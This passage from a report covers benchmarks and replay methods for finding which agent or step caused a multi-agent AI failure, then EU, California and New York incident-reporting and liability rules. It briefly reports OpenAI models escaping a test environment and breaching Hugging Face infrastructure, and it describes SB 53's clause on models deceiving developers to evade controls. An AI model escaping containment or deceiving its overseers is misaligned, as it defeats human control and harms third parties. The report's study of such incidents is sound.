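Calculating Shapley values for four faults also requires knowing what would happen under 16 combinations of them, and for 20 faults there are more than a million. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample of orderings. Shah (2026) tested this in *Causal Agent Replay* on a simulated three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for the third. They add up to slightly less than 1 because the simulated steps sometimes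 go wrong again when rerun.

### Who&When and its 2025 results

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. In 126 of the runs, software assembled a team of agents for the task, and the logs average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from a team that people designed, and their logs average about 29 steps. The tasks are general assistant work, such as finding facts on the web and combining them.

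Human experts labelled one responsible agent and one decisive step for each failure. They discussed the cases they were unsure about and checked each other's work, so the benchmark's answers are a consensus. The researchers then tested three ways of having a language model search a log:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning and decides at each step whether the mistake has happened, stopping at the first yes.
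- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step is left.

In 2025, the best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the faulty step. A random guess among nine steps would be right about 11% of the time, so the models were of little use for finding the step. Models identified the agent best when they read the whole log at once, and the step best when they read the log one step at a time.

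Part of the problem was that the logs in Who&When record what the agents produced but not everything they received. According to Chen and colleagues, developers could not reliably find the faulty step from such logs in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. In the refund run, such a log might contain the £400 draft but not the policy the model had read, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had misread the current policy or followed an old one.

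### Higher scores in 2026

Results on Who&When have improved a lot since then. In the recent comparisons covered here, the best result on all 184 cases comes from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), whose method identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the faulty step in 50.0%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a program on successful runs to flag unusual steps in failed ones. The program passes the most unusual fifth of the steps, and the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls, to a language model that makes the final choice.

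*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how agents use each other's work. In one example, a program correctly finds that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. The method estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks whether the later step used that information faithfully. This helps to separate an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. In tests on four sets of runs, the check raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

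New general-purpose models do almost as well without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several of them to find the mistake. The table compares their result for Anthropic's Opus 5 with the two methods above:

| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
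|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Opus 5, from Zheng and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Small differences between the rows mean little. The percentages for Opus 5 are consistent with a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, in which case a single long log would change the long-log score by 3.6 points. The gap between short and long logs is much larger and appears in all three rows. On long logs, even the best of these methods pick the wrong step about two times in three.

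Zheng and colleagues argue that making models bigger isn't enough to close the gap, and point out that some small models did worse than even smaller ones. But in their own results on the short logs, the old, small models found the faulty step in 8% to 22% of cases, compared with 43% to 52% for the new, large commercial models.

They also found that small models may contain more information about the mistake than their answers show. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to find the faulty step from a model's internal activity. For one model with seven billion parameters, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's answers were right on at most 14.3%. The comparison favours the probe, though, because the probe learned from labelled failures in the same benchmark and the model didn't.

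### Planted mistakes are easier to find

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so some researchers create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, contains 12,326 of them. Its creators replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, then insert a mistake, so they know where it is.

Methods score much higher on planted mistakes than on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to pick out the faulty step in a run by comparing the wording of the steps. It found 90.9% of the planted mistakes, but only 27.1% of the faulty steps in TraceElephant and 37.5% in a set of 126 natural failures from Who&When. Guo and colleagues' method found 80.9% of the planted mistakes and 31.0% of the natural ones in runs from the same hand-designed team of agents.

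Run length probably explains some of the difference. Guo and colleagues' score fell to 56.1% on planted failures with more than seven agent steps, which is still well above 31.0%. Planted mistakes may also look different from natural ones. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the task from their program, it still found 86.8% of the planted mistakes, possibly by detecting something about the form of the inserted text.

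When researchers insert a mistake into a run on purpose, the logs can reveal where it is. In 636 of the 811 runs that Guo and colleagues examined, a record of the instructions matched every step except the one with the inserted mistake. They removed this record before testing. A method with access to it might score well just by finding the mismatch, without any analysis of why the run failed.

### What a full trace adds

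For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues ran three agent systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed. Two of the systems are teams like those in Who&When, and the third is a single agent that fixes software. Each trace includes the instructions, messages and tool results that each agent received, as well as its output, and comes with a runnable copy of the system.

To measure the effect of this information, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o different amounts of it:

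| What the model could use | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and replays | 67% | 33% |

Giving the model the full trace raised its accuracy at finding the faulty step by about three-quarters. Most of the gain came from the agents' inputs, since accuracy fell to 19% when only those were left out. The model was also given the correct result of each task, which an investigator may not have. Without it, the best scores fell to 61% for identifying the agent at fault and 28% for identifying the step. Newer models would probably do better, given how much scores on Who&When have improved.

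Early mistakes were the hardest to find in the hand-designed team. Accuracy was 8% for faulty steps in the first third of the run and 52% for those in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a search fails 20 steps later, whereas a late mistake often contradicts something already in the log. If the same happens in real incidents, investigators who rely on these tools will too often blame the agents that carried out a plan instead of the agent that made it.

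### How far do experts agree?

Three people labelled the failures in TraceElephant. Their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on the faulty agent and 0.64 on the faulty step. The step figure is just below the usual minimum of 0.67. They then discussed their disagreements until the labels were unanimous, but a different group might have settled on different steps.

Kim and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that many failures have no single faulty step. They hired three experts to read 289 failed runs independently and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The experts sometimes disagreed about what the agents should have done. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first,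 while another might accept one that starts by writing code.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about the main cause, because the experts could mark any number of steps. They might have agreed on the worst mistake and differed only over minor ones. Still, if experts often choose different steps, a method that scores 50% on Who&When may have given a reasonable answer in some of the cases scored as wrong.

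In and colleagues conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks came from assuming one right answer rather than from weak models. To test this, they had models rank the steps by how likely they were to be at fault, and compared these rankings with the experts'. A perfect match scores 1. On short runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and a random ranking scored 0.31. On long runs, the scores were 0.44 and 0.13. The models did better than chance, but 0.44 is far from a perfect match, so long logs seem to be difficult even when several answers count as right.

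People agree more on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* sorts failures on programming tasks into categories that separate an agent's mistakes from defects in the task. Human labellers reached a kappa of 0.93, and a model that could run the code reached 0.83. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to defects in the task.

### Replaying the run

Reading a log can't show what would have happened if a step had been different. Investigators can get better evidence by changing the step and running the rest of the task again, as AISI and Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 incident. Shah's software offers five kinds of change:

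- let the same model make its decision again
- force a particular decision
- replace the result of a tool
- edit the earlier messages
- swap the model from that step onwards

The last of these is a form of *component swapping*, in which an investigator replaces one part of the system and keeps the others. It comes closest to testing component causation. Suppose the shop reruns the refund task 100 times with each of these changes (the numbers are invented):

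| Change | Overpayments in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Current policy replaces the old one | 2 |
| A different model drafts the refund | 30 |
| The payment tool refuses amounts above £300 | 0 |

The old policy, the drafting model and the missing limit all made a difference. With the other model, at least 50 of the 80 overpayments would not have happened. So if nothing else is known about the original run, the probability that the choice of model was a but-for cause is at least 50/80, or 62.5%, ignoring sampling error.

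That figure depends on the replacement model. A weaker model might have overpaid 90 times, which would make the original look like a good choice. The investigator also has to swap only the drafting model. If the checking agent's model is swapped too, the test can't show which of the two changes affected the result.

Having the same model decide again is simpler, but the result is easy to misread because rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it. Even a harmless early step can therefore seem to affect the outcome. Shah addresses this by attributing the failure to the latest step at which a new decision still changes the result. In the refund run, that would probably be the payment, as it is under TraceElephant's definition. But this test can miss a component that fails every time. If the search tool always returns the old policy, rerunning it changes nothing, so the test doesn't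 identify it as faulty. To find the fault, the investigator has to replace the tool's result with the right document.

Researchers also use replays to label failures automatically. *AgenTracer* combines replays with planted mistakes to produce training data for a small model that looks for the faulty step. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, that model found 32.1% of the faulty steps on Who&When.

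TraceElephant's replays are more limited than the definition they support. The language model suggests up to three possible mistakes, and the software reruns the task with an instruction to avoid one of them, checking only whether the agents behave better over the next three steps. Chen and colleagues stop there because correcting one step often didn't save the task and longer reruns add more randomness. Their replays therefore test whether an agent made a local mistake, but not whether the task would have succeeded without it.

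### Obstacles to replay

The most basic obstacle is randomness. Even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make output predictable, a model on a company's servers can give different answers to the same input, because the servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine could repeat a run exactly, but many agents use models that only the developer can run. When investigators can't repeat a run exactly, they have to compare failure rates, and telling a rate of 80% from one of 70% takes roughly 300 reruns of each version.

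A rerun may also test a different model, if the developer has since updated or withdrawn the version involved in the incident. If the overpayment doesn't recur, the update may have fixed the problem, or the original overpayment may have happened by chance.

Even with the right model, the conditions of the original run may have changed. Web pages change, databases get new entries, and the agent's memory may be gone. Some actions are also unsafe to repeat. For example, rerunning a refund 100 times could pay out 100 real refunds. Shah uses imitation tools and leaves real ones with side effects out of scope. An imitation payment tool may behave differently from the real one, and the agent may detect that it is in a test.

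The number of runs needed rises quickly when investigators want to divide blame among several steps. Ten steps have 1,024 combinations, so running each combination 20 times would take 20,480 runs for one incident. Testing only a sample of the combinations takes fewer runs but makes each step's share of the blame less certain. A company might pay for such an analysis after a death, but probably not after a £200 overpayment.

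### Failed tasks and real injuries

The failures in these benchmarks are wrong answers and broken code, and nobody was hurt. The accuracy figures may not carry over to injuries in the field, because each benchmark task has either a correct answer or tests that the software must pass. After an injury, people may disagree about what the agent should have done.

A run can also do harm while succeeding at its task. The refund agent could pay the right amount but send a stranger the receipt, which has the customer's address on it. A benchmark that checks only the amount would count that run as a success, so there would be no failure to attribute to a step.

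The trace may also end before the harm begins. When a language model advises a clinician, as in the Kenyan clinics, a trace can show what the model recommended and what information it had. It usually can't show whether the clinician would have made the same decision alone, or whether the patient would have recovered with different treatment. Someone who finds the faulty step in the trace still has to answer both questions before blaming that step for an injury.

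## How much proof of cause do reporting and liability rules require?

Companies often have to report an incident before anyone knows its cause, and an injured person can sometimes win compensation without knowing which part of a product failed. In the US, medical device makers must report when their product may have contributed to a harm, and car companies must report certain crashes if the automation was on in the preceding 30 seconds. Newer AI rules set different thresholds, and few require information about the machine learning component.

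### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report any "serious incident" to the national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

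The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "leads to" as a but-for test. An incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have happened without it. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, and a doctor who relies on that reading makes a wrong diagnosis. The doctor's mistake doesn't break the causal chain. The test applies to the whole AI system, so it requires system causation, and the provider doesn't have to separate a trained model from the hand-written code around it.

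The draft also excludes harm due to users' "unexpected errors", so a company could avoid reporting by deciding that nobody could have expected a user's mistake. US device rules, by contrast, count user error as a contribution.

The draft also leaves unclear whether errors at the expected rate count as incidents. It lists misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. For example, a face recognition system that misidentified one person in a thousand, as its documentation predicts, would have misclassified that person without deviating from its stated performance.

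### When the clock starts

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If the incident involves a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, with shorter limits of 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

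The 15-day limit is less strict than it looks, because an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that doubts the link can argue that it isn't yet aware of a serious incident. This argument is harder to make about a death, because the provider must report a death once it suspects a link.

The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission would count software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as possible alterations. To replay an incident involving a learned component, investigators need the version that was running at the time. But Article 73 requires only notice, so it doesn't stop the provider from installing an update once it has told the authorities about it.

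### Which rules apply now?

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* delayed most of the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The incident rule, Article 73, was not formally part of this delay. The amended *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for Article 73. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also treats the delay as limited to Chapter III, which doesn't include Article 73. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists incident reporting for AI in certain regulated products as applicable since August.

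However, the rule binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them are in the delayed chapter. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system, and so nothing to report, until December 2027. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026.

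Even when all the rules apply, they will add little information about the products with the best records. Under the AI Act, providers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, while injuries stay under device law. Article 73 does not cover cars. The July amendments moved machinery into the same group as cars, although the Commission must add matching requirements, including incident reporting, to machinery law by August 2028.

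### A duty that concerns the model itself

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. They can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must report if a model "causes or is reasonably suspected to have caused" a serious harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Companies update these reports every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

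This rule comes unusually close to testing whether a component caused the harm, because it concerns the model's role rather than that of the product built on it. At first it requires only reasonable suspicion, which is sensible when the root cause may take months to find.

But the duty may not cover some of the most worrying behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

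The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the reporting duty begins when a model goes on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach mainly on a research model it had never released. Nobody has shown measurable harm in the wiki case, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, the largest and most capable general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

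- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned numbers), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this

Only the deception clause can require a report before anyone has been harmed. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

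SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion is a test of whether one component caused the harm, and the developer is the first to apply it.

### Who reports when a product does the harm?

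Suppose a start-up uses another company's frontier model to build an assistant that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The assistant gives a heart attack a low priority, the ambulance comes late and the caller dies.

Under the AI Act, the start-up is the provider and would have to report within 10 days, once the high-risk rules clearly apply to it. The ambulance service would have to inform the start-up immediately, which the European Commission takes to mean within 24 hours. If the ambulance service couldn't reach the start-up, it would have to report instead. The model's developer would also have to report if it reasonably suspected that the model had caused the death. If the developer had also built the assistant, it would report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

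Probably nobody would have to report the death under the California and New York laws. One death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and a badly ranked call isn't obviously a loss of control. The start-up isn't a frontier developer unless it trained a frontier model itself. If the assistant had ignored an order to stop and injured someone, the model's developer might have to report it, but the start-up might be the only one that knew what had happened.

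| Rule | Link to the harm | Who reports | Deadline | The emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Reasonably likely; suspicion is enough for a death | Provider of the system | 2 to 15 days | Reportable |
| EU code, general-purpose models | Reasonable suspicion about the model | Provider of the model | 2 to 15 days | Reportable if the developer suspects the model |
| SB 53 | One of four defined events | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Probably not reportable |
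| RAISE Act | Same definition | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | Probably not reportable |

### Compensation without finding the faulty part

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems that people use online, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that a company was careless. The maker of a component is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective.

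A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose what it has. The directive also tells courts to presume a defect in three situations:

- The company doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation too. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

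If a robot lawnmower drives over the foot of a woman sitting in her garden, she can sue the manufacturer without knowing which component failed. The fault might lie in one supplier's network for recognising people, another supplier's bump sensor, or the manufacturer's own code for stopping the blades. The mower is presumed defective because driving over a person is an obvious malfunction, and the defect is presumed to have caused her injury because a cut foot is typical damage. Unless the manufacturer rebuts these presumptions, she wins by establishing system causation.

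If she sues the network's supplier instead, she has to establish component causation, perhaps with help from the fallback rule. She has little reason to try. The manufacturer may later sue the supplier to recover its money, but the two companies could easily settle in private. The public record might then never show whether the network was at fault.

Under the directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the victim. In Miami, the jury made Tesla pay only its 33% share of the compensatory damages. A manufacturer in the same position under the directive would owe the victims the full amount, although it could try to recover some of it from the driver.

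### When "likely" decides the case

A claim over a missed diagnosis is harder to prove than one over a lawnmower, because a single missed diagnosis isn't an obvious malfunction. The patient would probably have to rely on the fallback rule. The directive doesn't define "likely" in that rule, so national courts will have to interpret it.

In the earlier example of a pneumonia program, an update raised the misses from 5 to 15 per 100 patients with the disease, so the chance that it caused a given miss was about 67%. If misses had risen only from 5 to 9, the chance would be about 44%. If the update was defective in both cases, a court that requires a probability of causation above 50%, and has no other evidence about individual patients, would find for all 15 patients in the first case and none of the nine in the second. The 15 would include five whom the update didn't harm, and the nine would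 include four whom it did. Under this standard, claimants win only if the update more than doubles the misses, however many patients it harms.

### Low and high thresholds

A reporting rule can allow more false positives than a court can, because a report doesn't make anyone pay damages. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine US industries. They warn that unhelpful reports can swamp the system if the threshold is too low. A low threshold also results in some harms being wrongly attributed to AI, as with the death reports about a blood glucose monitor.

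But early warnings can be worth the burden of reporting them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A rule that requires reports only after a serious injury would miss nearly all of these incidents. The AI Act requires incident reports only after harm has occurred, except for some breaches of rights.

A high or vague reporting threshold lets the company decide whether to report, and the company usually holds the logs and has reasons not to report. When it was unclear which documents about safety defects US carmakers had to hand over, some denied that there were any defects. One later recalled its vehicles for the problem under investigation. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. States that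 closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

Companies also have a fair objection to undefined terms in the AI Act, which make it hard to design a reporting process. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes broad industry criticism of these terms. The draft guidance partly addresses this by limiting reportable breaches of fundamental rights to large-scale, significant ones. That should reduce the number of reports, but each company must now judge which breaches are large-scale and significant.

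Wei and Heim suggest that companies report the most severe incidents in phases, giving notice soon after discovery and adding the results of their investigation later. The AI Act allows this, and it seems the best compromise, as long as nobody counts the first notices as findings of cause.

The draft guidance wants reports to provide early warnings and also to hold companies accountable. These aims conflict because people report less freely when they fear a fine. US aviation separates them by letting staff send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. The regulator generally can't use these reports as grounds for penalties, and NASA has received more than two million since 1975. The same model did badly on the railways, where only 23 of 800 companies joined. AI developers compete hard and share little about their models, so participation among them may also be low.

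### Duties to keep logs

All these rules work better if someone has kept the evidence. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but these duties are in the delayed chapter. If the incident rule already applies, companies must investigate causes although the Act does not yet require them to keep the logs they would need.

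Six months is much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic stored inputs and outputs by default in 2025, but short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the directive, an injured person must generally sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and within 10 years of the product going on the market. A missed tumour could easily be discovered after the logs have been deleted.

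The directive gives companies a reason to log. If the law requires a product to record its operation and the product can't, a court can presume that it is defective. Claimants can't use the AI Act's logging rules to seek this presumption while those rules are on hold.

The company that sells a product may also depend on a supplier for the evidence. European Union law requires written agreements in which suppliers of AI models and other components specify the information and technical access they will give the provider of a high-risk system. These agreements could help an investigator tell a model's error from a fault in the surrounding code, but the requirement is also in the delayed chapter. For systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to retain data.

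An order that comes after an incident may be too late to preserve evidence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants providers of general-purpose models to document relevant information continuously because others may have overwritten or lost the evidence by the time a provider learns of an incident. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a log that explains an agent's decision may also contain a customer's messages. Sidhu and colleagues caution that removing names doesn't fully solve this, because attackers can sometimes work out whose data it is.
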